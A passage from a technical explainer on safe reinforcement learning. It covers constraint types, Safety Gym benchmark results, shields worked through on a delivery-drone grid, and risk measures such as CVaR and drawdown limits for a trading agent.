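An agent can meet the limit on expected cost and still have many bad episodes. In the two-policy example, half of the episodes have a cost of 10 and the other half have a cost of 40, which exceeds the designer's limit, even though the expected cost of 25 meets it.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort out the stricter alternatives. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. An almost-sure constraint requires that probability to be zero. Either the total over an episode or the cost at each separate step can be subject to a limit. Applied to the example, with C for an episode's total cost and c for the cost of one step, they give very different results:

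| Type of limit | Requirement | Best mixture | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total | average of C ≤ 25 | fast in 50% of episodes | 8 |
| Chance constraint | C ≤ 25 in at least 90% of episodes | fast in 10% | 6.4 |
| Almost sure, total | C ≤ 25 in every episode | always slow | 6 |
| Almost sure, every step | c = 0 at every step | neither policy | none |

A limit can also apply to the expected harm at each step. That stops an agent from concentrating all its permitted harm in one dangerous minute, but any single step can still go wrong. Limiting conditional value at risk, the average outcome in, say, the worst 5% of episodes, is another way to deal with the bad cases.

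A limit on expected cost does restrict extreme outcomes a little. Costs can't be negative, so if the average total per episode is 25, at most one episode in ten can have a total of 250 or more. The designer can also define the cost so that its expected total is a probability. For example, if a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the probability of a crash. A limit of 0.01 then allows at most one crash per 100 flights on average.

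Such a limit is hard to learn from because crashes are rare. In the Safety Gym experiments, the Point and Car agents updated their policies after every 30 episodes. If an agent's true crash rate were 2 per cent, twice the limit, a batch of 30 episodes would contain no crash about 55 per cent of the time. The Lagrangian rule would then lower λ even though the policy crashed too often. A batch with even one crash would raise λ sharply.

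Chance constraints on total cost raise a further problem, because the probability of exceeding a total can't be split into a sum over steps. Learning algorithms depend on this kind of split, which works for the expected total because it is the sum of the expected costs at each step. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gets around this by adding the remaining budget to the state, so a robot with 3 units of cost left is in a different state from one in the same place with 20 left. The chance of a violation from any state is then the average of the chances from the states that may come next, which a program can compute by working backwards from the end.

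Lu and Yi prove that, with high probability, their algorithm finds a policy that meets the chance constraint and does nearly as well as the best policy that keeps a small safety margin. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm could do this with fewer samples in the worst case. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states. It also assumes that the learner can use a simulator to sample the result of any action in any state, including the dangerous ones, and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem.

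Few methods for limiting expected harm guarantee safety while the agent is learning. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms of this type that learn by acting in the environment. One has a proof of safety both during and after training, five have a proof that applies only after learning has converged, and the other 12 have neither. CPO is among the 12 because its bound allows some excess over the limit at every update. Of the eight algorithms listed for limits that must hold at every step with probability one, seven have a proof that covers training. Some of these correct an unsafe action before the robot carries it out, so they don't depend on the agent having learned to avoid it.

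### Results during training and afterwards

The first Safety Gym results came as a surprise. Ray and colleagues tested CPO and two Lagrangian agents on 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty. For comparison, they trained two agents without any limit, using PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms for improving a policy in small steps. The table gives averages relative to PPO, which scores 1 on every measure:

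| Algorithm | Return after training | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step over all of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO, which bounds each update, still had well over half of PPO's excess cost at the end, while the Lagrangian agents removed nearly all of it. This contradicted the 2017 results, and Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations and concluded that the new tasks were harder. They had also left out the learned prediction of danger that most of the earlier experiments used.

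The Lagrangian agents earned only a quarter to a third as much reward as PPO. On the walking robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned none and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5 per cent of PPO's reward. The same robot learned to walk well without a limit, so the Lagrangian agents had failed to combine walking with safety.

The last column covers all of training. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so an agent that met the limit on average over that time could still take 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo agents trained for ten times as long and could take 2.5 million under the same condition. Ray and colleagues suggest that agents with a model of the world or a store of past experience, which these agents lacked, might do better.

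Ji and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 and added more robots, camera images and tasks for several agents at once. Their results for finished policies are more mixed. PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the limit of 25 on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each did so on 8. Some of these successes mean little because the policy earned so little reward. On the Goal task with Doggo, for example, PPO-Lagrangian incurred no cost but earned only 5 per cent of PPO's return.

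The newer benchmark also includes six tasks in which a robot gets more reward for running faster but must stay under a speed limit. CPO met the cost limit on all six, PPO-Lagrangian on five and TRPO-Lagrangian on four. Ji and colleagues link the difference from the navigation results to the high randomness of the navigation tasks, which makes an algorithm's performance vary more.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many later comparisons report only the return and cost of the final policy. Two algorithms with equally safe final policies may have caused very different amounts of harm during training.

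Researchers have moved towards a harder target for final policies. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero on the more crowded Safety-Gymnasium tasks and compares its method with ten earlier ones, including CPO and both Lagrangian agents. It measures the probability that a finished policy is safe, as well as its average cost. A method needs a safety probability of only 50 per cent to count among the best on reward. A robot whose violations could injure someone would need a far more reliable policy.

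The most encouraging recent result is about safety during training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent called JointSAC on eight speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and three other running tasks, with an added disturbance that pushed the robot towards a violation or hindered its progress. Over five training runs, JointSAC learned steadily with a cost per episode close to zero. This is far below an allowance of 25, although speed-limit tasks were already the easier kind for CPO, and a cost close to zero can still include an occasional violation. Measuring such rare events takes many episodes, so faster benchmarks such as *CRAX* (2026) are useful.

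### Whether the final policy meets the limit

An agent can meet the limit on average over training and still finish with a policy that breaks it. The agent that keeps switching between the fast and slow policies averages a cost of 25 over each pair of updates. An engineer who stops training after an odd-numbered update may get the slow policy, but stopping one update later would then give the fast policy, which has a cost of 40.

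The engineer could reproduce the average by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each episode. This is cumbersome for a neural network with thousands of updates, and people usually want to install one policy. Theorists have therefore looked for last-iterate guarantees, which apply to the final policy.

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, damp the oscillation with two extra terms. One rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, so that it shifts gradually from one action to another as λ changes. The other pulls λ back towards zero at every update:

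λ ← (1 − ητ)·λ + η·(J_C − d)

Here η is the step size and τ sets the strength of both terms. Tran and colleagues also keep λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

In the two-policy example with τ = 1, this has a stable resting point where the agent chooses the fast policy in about 50.4 per cent of episodes and the expected cost is about 25.13. The expected cost is slightly over the limit, by τλ, the amount needed to balance the pull on λ. A designer can reduce this excess by making τ smaller, or cancel it by setting the limit slightly lower.

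Tran and colleagues prove that the final policy can come as close as the designer likes to the best return and to meeting the limit. In problems small enough to list every state, the number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of the required accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes. The best earlier analysis of this approach gave a factor of about 16,000. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) pursues the same goal.

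For larger problems, Tran and colleagues assume that the agent can estimate returns and costs accurately from a limited set of features, that the policy network can closely represent each update, and that at least one policy stays within the limit by some margin. In their experiment, on a synthetic problem that fits these assumptions, the new method settled while the version without the extra terms oscillated more. A walking robot controlled by a neural network may not fit the assumptions. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so the final policy could still be the half-and-half mixture, in which every second episode has a cost of 40.

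Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, point out that a policy within the limit in simulation may exceed it in the real world, where actions have slightly different effects. They require the limit to hold under all transition probabilities within a set distance of the simulator's. Strong duality then fails, so the usual argument for adjusting λ no longer works. The best action can also depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used, so Ganguly and Ghosh, like Lu and Yi, add the remaining budget to the state.

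The algorithm keeps any violation below a chosen error with high probability, in problems with a finite number of states. The designer still has to choose how far the real world may differ from the simulator, and the guarantee no longer applies if the actual difference is larger.

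## A delivery drone: blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that could lead to an outcome the designer has ruled out. A limit on expected cost, by contrast, restricts only an average. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a drone that has to deliver a package across a grid of buildings in gusty wind.

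As with the helicopter, a program can detect a crash at once, but the drone may have made the mistake that caused it several moves earlier, when it entered a gap too narrow to fly through safely in that wind. The reward can also favour that mistake, because the shortest route often runs close to the walls.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

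With a pre-shield, the agent learns as if the forbidden actions didn't exist, and every reward follows an action that the agent itself chose. Some common algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm without such a version.

A post-shield is easier to add, even to a finished policy, but it can distort what an agent learns during training. Suppose the agent chooses east, the shield sends the drone north instead, and the drone gets closer to its target. If the program credits the reward to east, the agent learns to prefer a move it never made. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the drone carried out. Frequent replacements can also slow exploration, so a post-shield may choose a replacement close to the original action or take the agent's second choice.

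In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning and considered two ways of scoring a rejected action. It can receive a penalty, which teaches the agent to avoid it, or the reward that its replacement earned. With either method, the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in a single step.

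If a learning algorithm is certain to converge without a shield, it also converges with one, as long as the shield never changes. The agent is still learning in an ordinary MDP, in which the shield either removes some actions or replaces them by a fixed rule.

### Working backwards from a collision

Engineers first need a model of the world to build a shield. The small grid below follows the example by Könighofer and colleagues, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. On each turn, the drone flies one cell north or east, and a southwest wind can turn either move into a diagonal one. A move north from 2A ends in 2B or, with a gust, in 3B. The flight ends safely when the drone reaches row E. The drone in the original example can also fly south and west, but extra moves can't make a safe cell dangerous.

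Next, the engineers mark the unsafe states. Here, buildings fill column 5 from row A to row D.

They then treat the wind as an opponent trying to cause a collision. Probabilities no longer matter, because the opponent can send a gust whenever it would help cause one. Computer scientists call this a safety game, and the drone wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

The program solves the game by working backwards. In the first round, it finds every cell from which the wind can force a collision on the next move. In 4A, a move east hits a building, and a gust during a move north makes the drone collide with 5B. 4B and 4C have the same problem, but 4D doesn't, because a move north from there ends in 4E or 5E, which are both clear.

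In the second round, the program treats those three dangerous cells like buildings. From 3B, a gust can push the drone into 4C when it flies north, and flying east ends in 4B or 4C, so 3B is dangerous too. 3A is also dangerous. The third round adds 2A, because the wind can force the drone from there into 3A or 3B. The fourth round finds no new dangerous cells, because the drone can leave 1A by flying north to 1B or 2B, so the program stops.

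| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | dangerous (round 1) | building |
| B | safe | safe | dangerous (round 2) | dangerous (round 1) | building |
| A | safe | dangerous (round 3) | dangerous (round 2) | dangerous (round 1) | building |

The finished shield allows an action only if all its possible results are safe. It therefore blocks east in 1A, 2B, 3C and 4D, and allows every action in the other six safe cells.

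In 1A the drone is still four columns from the nearest building, so a simple proximity alarm would not stop it from moving east. But that move may end in 2A, and from there three gusts in a row would carry the drone into 5D, whether it tried to fly north or east.

Every safe cell has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another safe or clear cell. A drone that starts in a safe cell therefore never hits a building, even on its first flight, as long as the wind behaves as the model assumes. The shield also blocks only the actions it must. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is a world consistent with the model in which taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

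### The first shields

Alshiekh and colleagues used this construction on a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The agent must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and must leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The program handles the three-second rule by including recent valve movements in the state, and the same approach helps with traffic rules.

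The resulting game has 602 states. Solving it produces a shield that stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flowed out.

Their other tests were also small. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The program built the shield in 2 seconds. A simulated car with a shield learned to drive round a block without ever hitting a wall, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without affecting the agent's performance.

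A shield often sped up learning because the agent spent less time on disastrous choices, but it didn't always lead to the best policy. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that could rank three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best route.

Könighofer and colleagues found a similar speed-up when they added a second drone to the grid and built the shield on the assumption that this drone was trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never collided in five training runs. An unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward but took several times as long to learn, because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task.

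### Putting a number on the wind

The safety game treats 2A and 4A as equally unacceptable, although a collision takes three gusts in a row from 2A and only one from 4A. In a city where a freak gust could blow the drone into a building from anywhere, the shield would classify every action as unsafe. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk of a collision is small enough.

Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable chance of a collision within h steps, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is a building and 0 if s is clear and no steps remain. Otherwise

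x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For each action, the program averages the risks of the possible next cells, and then it keeps the lowest average. It starts with h = 0 and works up.

Suppose every move has a 5 per cent chance of a gust, and the horizon h is five moves, which is long enough for this grid. From 4C, a move north leads to safety 95 per cent of the time and into a building otherwise, so the risk is 0.05. The risk from 4B is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975. From 3B, the drone hits a building only if it meets two gusts in a row, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The program can then compare the two moves from 3A:

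- north: 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.0975 = 0.00725
- east: 0.95 × 0.142625 + 0.05 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.140

The figure 0.142625 is the risk from 4A, where the drone needs three moves north without a gust. The lowest achievable risk from 3A is therefore about 0.7 per cent. The full grid looks like this:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | building |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | building |
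| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% | building |
| A | 0 | 0.0125% | 0.725% | 14.26% | building |

The designer now chooses a threshold, and the shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than that. Each action's risk is calculated by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Flying east from 3C has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 per cent, so a shield with a 3 per cent threshold blocks it and one with a 5 per cent threshold allows it. A threshold of zero gives the same shield as the safety game.

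The designer also has to choose a horizon. A drone that flies forever with a small risk on every move will almost certainly crash at some point, so an unlimited horizon makes the shield nearly as strict as the worst-case version. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

They tested thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent on a larger grid, with a 5 per cent chance on each move that the wind would displace the drone and a horizon of 20 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a fairly high risk of collision. With a threshold of 3 or 5 per cent, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way round and ended with a lower reward. The agents with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent learned faster and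 earned more reward than the other two.

### When every step is allowed but the total risk is too high

Könighofer and colleagues also describe a puzzle in which an agent makes four decisions, each between a safe action A and a risky action B. The overall chance of disaster must not exceed 10 per cent, and a policy meets this limit if it chooses B at most once. Should the shield allow B at the second decision?

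Suppose B causes a disaster 8 per cent of the time. At each decision, the shield calculates that choosing B now and A from then on carries a total risk of 8 per cent, so it allows B. An agent that chooses B all four times therefore has a 28 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.92⁴), even though the shield approved every step.

The designer could forbid B altogether, but in many problems a rule this strict would leave the agent with no allowed action. Or the shield could keep a record and allow B only if the agent hasn't chosen it before. Könighofer and colleagues consider this hard to compute, and conservative because it restricts the agent for past risks that did no harm. They prefer a shield that checks each step without considering earlier ones, and accept that the agent may exceed the overall limit. That is reasonable if the designer cares about the danger from the current step onward,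 but such a shield can't guarantee that at most one flight in ten will crash.

A horizon that is too short causes a similar failure. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other earned more but risked slipping into an unsafe state. The shield's threshold was 5 per cent. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road and reached an unsafe state in 40.1 per cent of its episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and never reached an unsafe state, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

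Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the puzzle by making the remaining risk allowance part of the state, much as Lu and Yi did with a cost budget. When the agent acts, it also assigns an allowance to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these allowances must not exceed the current allowance. An unsafe state always has an allowance of 1, and no state can have an allowance below its lowest achievable risk.

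In the puzzle, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.1. If it chooses B, the allowance q for the states in which it survives has to satisfy

0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × q ≤ 0.1

so q is at most about 0.022. That is too little to choose B again with certainty. The agent could still choose it with a probability of about 27 per cent, which would use up the allowance exactly and bring the total risk to 10 per cent.

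Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the overall limit during and after training. In their experiments, which included a version of *Pacman* with a 1 per cent limit on the risk of meeting a ghost, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout and earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. But the extra information makes the problem larger and can slow learning.

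No shield can both guarantee an overall limit on the chance of a crash and allow every policy that meets that limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a five-state example. Suppose the wind sends a drone into one of two streets with equal probability. In each street, the drone can either fly safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the overall limit is a 50 per cent chance of crashing. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the streets meets the limit, whichever street it is. But a shield that allows both of these policies has to allow the shortcut in each street, so it also allows a policy that takes the shortcut in both and always crashes.

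When the agent chooses the shortcut in the first street, the shield has no information about what the agent would do in the second. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. If it allows the shortcut, it has to block the shortcut in the second street, which interferes with the other acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore aim for a shield that could not allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through the agent's past choices one by one and allows each if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. It can do this from existing records or between episodes as the agent learns, but not during an episode, because the agent could then break the limit even though each version of the shield was safe.

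They tested the shields on a simulated delivery drone that crashed in 24 per cent of flights without one, with a limit of 20 per cent:

| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the added risk of each step | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Updated between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from existing records | 20.0% | 65.6% |

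The step-by-step shield failed as expected from the puzzle. It allowed almost every action and left the risk unchanged. The last two shields stayed within the limit while allowing more than half of the agent's choices. The results are less clear for other agents, and the method requires a complete model of the environment.

### If the model is wrong

These guarantees hold for a real drone only if the model is right. In the small grid, the shield would allow a move north from 1A, but a gust strong enough to push the drone two columns east could carry it to 3B, a dangerous cell. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limitation into the game. If the world does something that the model rules out, the game counts it as a win for the agent, and the shield no longer guarantees safety. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety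 of an action depends on the state.

A common remedy is to estimate a range for each probability and plan for the worst values in it. Suppose engineers record 1,000 moves from a cell and count 50 gusts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true probability of a gust lies between about 0.7 and 9.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If this range applies to both 3C and 4C, the worst case for a drone flying east from 3C is a 99.3 per cent chance of reaching 4C without a gust, then a 9.3 per cent chance of meeting one there. The calculated risk rises from 4.75 to about 9.2 per cent, so a shield with a 5 per cent threshold blocks a move it would have allowed if the engineers had known the true probabilities.

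In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compared shields based on such ranges with shields based on single best estimates. They sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. With small and moderate samples, the shields based on best estimates often missed the required level of safety, while those based on ranges met it but earned somewhat less reward. In one version of *Pacman*, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that the program couldn't build a shield.

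Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to detect rare failures, so the case for the method depends mainly on the proof. The sampling also requires a simulator, because it would be impractical to fly a real drone next to a wall thousands of times to measure the wind there.

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) avoid new flights by building the ranges from existing data. They assume that the engineers know which states are unsafe and which moves between states are possible, even if they don't know the probabilities. Their shield ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable, so it has the weakness described in the puzzle.

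Brorholt and colleagues make the same assumption about possible moves, but their program learns the probabilities while the agent explores, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. In one test, similar to the drone in the wind, an agent has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, which is more likely to drag it in the closer it gets. Without a shield, the finished policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes. With the learned shield, it crashed in about 4 per cent. A shield based on the true probabilities led to roughly the same crash rate but more than twice the reward.

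At the start of training, the program has no data, so it rates almost every action as unsafe. An agent that always followed the shield might never collect the data to correct this, so Brorholt and colleagues let it ignore the shield on the 5 per cent of steps when it explored at random. This improved the final policy in some of their tests, but the agent can crash on any of those steps. Rebuilding the shield also disrupted learning in three of the five test environments, where reward dropped after the first update because the agent suddenly had a different set of actions to choose from.

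Other researchers replace the model with a critic, a neural network that learns to predict risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains one to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. On simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks one step at a time, and the agent performed equally well. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends only on the critic's accuracy, although the theory mainly covers environments without randomness. A critic is most likely to be inaccurate early in training, when the agent has little experience and most needs protection.

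### Too many states, or no safe action

Working backwards through a safety game takes time proportional to the size of the model, but models grow quickly. A drone on a grid of 20 cells has 20 possible positions. Two drones have 400 combinations of positions, and three have 8,000. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, and that real applications may need far more.

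The usual remedy is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. A shield for the drone needs information about the wind and the buildings but not the temperature or the delivery address. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' 2025 shield for *Pacman* ignores the coins. Since each coin can be present or already collected, ten coins would multiply the number of states by 1,024. Without them, more than 100,000 states remained, and the program could still build the shield. Engineers can divide continuous positions and speeds into cells, as long as the shield allows for the worst case within each cell.

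A shield also works only if a safe action is available. If the drone in the small grid starts in 4A, no shield can guarantee that it won't crash. The designer can raise the risk threshold or choose another starting point. A drone with a probabilistic shield can also run out of safe actions mid-flight. With a 3 per cent threshold, the shield allows a move north from 3B, but a gust may then blow the drone into 4C, where every action has a risk of at least 5 per cent.

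Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fallback for such states, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action left. Braking helps only if it works from the state the drone is already in, and the helicopter team's fallback failed to meet that condition in 2009. Brorholt and colleagues allow any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. In an aircraft-avoidance task with a 5 per cent threshold, their shield had to use this rule most of the time, and the finished policy was unsafe in about 8 per cent of episodes.

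### What the specification leaves out

A shield enforces only the rules its designers write down. If they mark the buildings on the map but forget a power line, the shield will let the drone fly into it. Könighofer and colleagues give a harder example. A shield can keep a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't guarantee that the vision system has identified an object correctly.

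Engineers can make a specification more complete by using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. For example, it can express the rule "reach the target within 30 minutes", which a program can check during the flight. A rule that the drone must eventually deliver the package is harder to check, because a drone that hasn't delivered yet might still do so later. A shield can still keep the drone out of states from which it can't deliver, for example by making sure the battery has enough charge. If the agent keeps exploring, this can be enough to ensure that it eventually delivers.

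Safety experts can review the specification without knowing how the agent learns, because it is separate from the reward. But the method gives them no way to discover a hazard that nobody thought of. A shield that checks a trading agent's orders has the same limitation. It can block a purchase the account can't afford, but someone has to define in writing every other kind of order it should stop.

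## A trading account: avoiding bankruptcy

Suppose a trading agent can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A winning bet doubles the stake and a losing one forfeits it. Each dollar staked on heads returns $1.20 on average, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes the whole account every time. After ten bets, its expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times what it started with. But the account is still solvent only if all ten bets win, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). The average comes entirely from that outcome, in which the account grows 1,024-fold.

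If the trader stakes a fraction f of the account instead, a win multiplies the account by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series, the account grows per bet at a rate of

0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f is 0.2. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly criterion, after a researcher at Bell Labs. With a stake of one fifth, expected wealth after ten bets is only 1.48 times the start, but the median outcome, six wins and four losses, is a gain of 22 per cent, and the account never reaches zero.

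People find this surprisingly hard. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on such a coin, with winnings capped at $250. Players who always staked 10 to 20 per cent of their balance would have reached the cap about 95 per cent of the time. Only 21 per cent did, and 28 per cent went bust. Eighteen of the 61 staked everything on a single flip.

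Bankruptcy differs from an ordinary loss because the agent can't bet again. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) defines ruin as a budget that reaches zero and stays there. Ruin also ends the agent's learning, and an agent that doesn't yet know which bets are favourable has to spend money to find out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) proves that no policy has the lowest probability of ruin in every environment.

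A program can detect bankruptcy by reading the account balance, and a bankrupt agent, like a crashed helicopter, earns nothing more. The coin example shows that this loss of future earnings doesn't deter an agent that maximizes only its average earnings.

One remedy is to change the reward. If the reward for each bet is the change in the logarithm of the account, maximising expected return means maximising growth, and the agent learns to stake a fifth of the account. It will never stake everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. However, this reward commits the agent to one attitude to risk, and a fairly bold one. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, a trader who stakes a fifth has on average a third of the original money left after ten bets. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) points out that somebody with a limited budget may regard such a loss as ruin.

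### Measuring bad outcomes

Researchers have several ways to make a trading agent more cautious, and they can disagree sharply. Take two strategies with ten equally likely results each, in thousands of dollars:

- Rare crash: −28, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8
- Rare windfall: −6, −6, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 30

| Measure | Rare crash | Rare windfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 99.4 | 99.4 |
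| Worst case | −28 | −6 |
| Value at risk (20%) | 1 | −6 |
| Conditional value at risk (20%) | −13.5 | −6 |

The oldest approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return. Variance measures how widely results spread around their average, and it counts a surprising gain as heavily as a surprising loss. The two strategies are mirror images, so they receive the same variance penalty.

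Value at risk (VaR) is the best result within a chosen share of the worst results. For the worst 20 per cent of ten results, it is the second-worst result. By this measure the first strategy looks much safer, because its second-worst result is a gain of 1. Its VaR would be the same whether the crash was −28 or −2,800.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result within the worst cases, and the designer chooses what fraction of cases to include. For the first strategy it is (−28 + 1)/2 = −13.5, and for the second it is −6. At 10 per cent, CVaR in this example equals the worst case, and at 100 per cent it is the ordinary average. A fraction in between can therefore avoid both the recklessness of the average and the extreme pessimism of Heger's worst-case criterion.

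An agent that maximises only CVaR can still be too cautious. Over ten flips of the favourable coin, no betting strategy has a 5 per cent CVaR above the starting balance, so the agent does best by never betting. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, mention a common alternative, which is to maximise the expected return while keeping CVaR above a set level.

A limit on CVaR does not rule out bankruptcy. If an account loses everything in the worst 1 per cent of cases and keeps 90 per cent of its value in the next worst 4 per cent, its CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is 72 per cent of its value. A designer who required at least 70 per cent would accept that risk.

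### Limiting the fall from the peak

All these measures depend only on the final result. An account that rises from $100,000 to $150,000, drops to $90,000 and finishes at $120,000 has gained 20 per cent, but at one point it had lost 40 per cent of its peak value. Traders call this fall from the peak a drawdown. To control it, an agent needs both the peak and the current balance in its state, because the drawdown depends on both.

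The simplest control is another penalty. The trading agent in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) loses reward in proportion to the square of its drawdown, so a fall twice as deep brings four times the penalty. This discourages deep falls without setting a maximum. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) adds a circuit breaker that forces the agent to sell. It also penalises dangerous positions and uses a language model to draw warnings from financial news. In its test on the NASDAQ market, the largest drawdown shrank only from 58.37 to 56.09 per cent.

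Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, works out a test that a program can apply before each trade:

largest possible loss on the trade, including costs ≤ V − (1 − d) · M

where V is the current value of the account, M is its peak so far and d is the drawdown limit. The right-hand side is the cushion, the amount the account can lose before it breaks the limit. With a 20 per cent limit, an account that peaked at $150,000 must stay above $120,000. If it now holds $130,000, the cushion is $10,000. If a share can lose at most 25 per cent before the next decision, the agent may hold up to $40,000 of it, ignoring costs.

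Hsieh proves that a trade passes the test if and only if no return within the assumed range can break the limit. The test is much like the drone's shield, which blocks a move only if the wind could then force a collision.

With a 20 per cent limit, a first stake of one fifth on the coin passes the test but uses the whole cushion. If that bet loses, the trader can never bet again, even though the coin is still favourable. Staking only part of the cushion each time avoids this.

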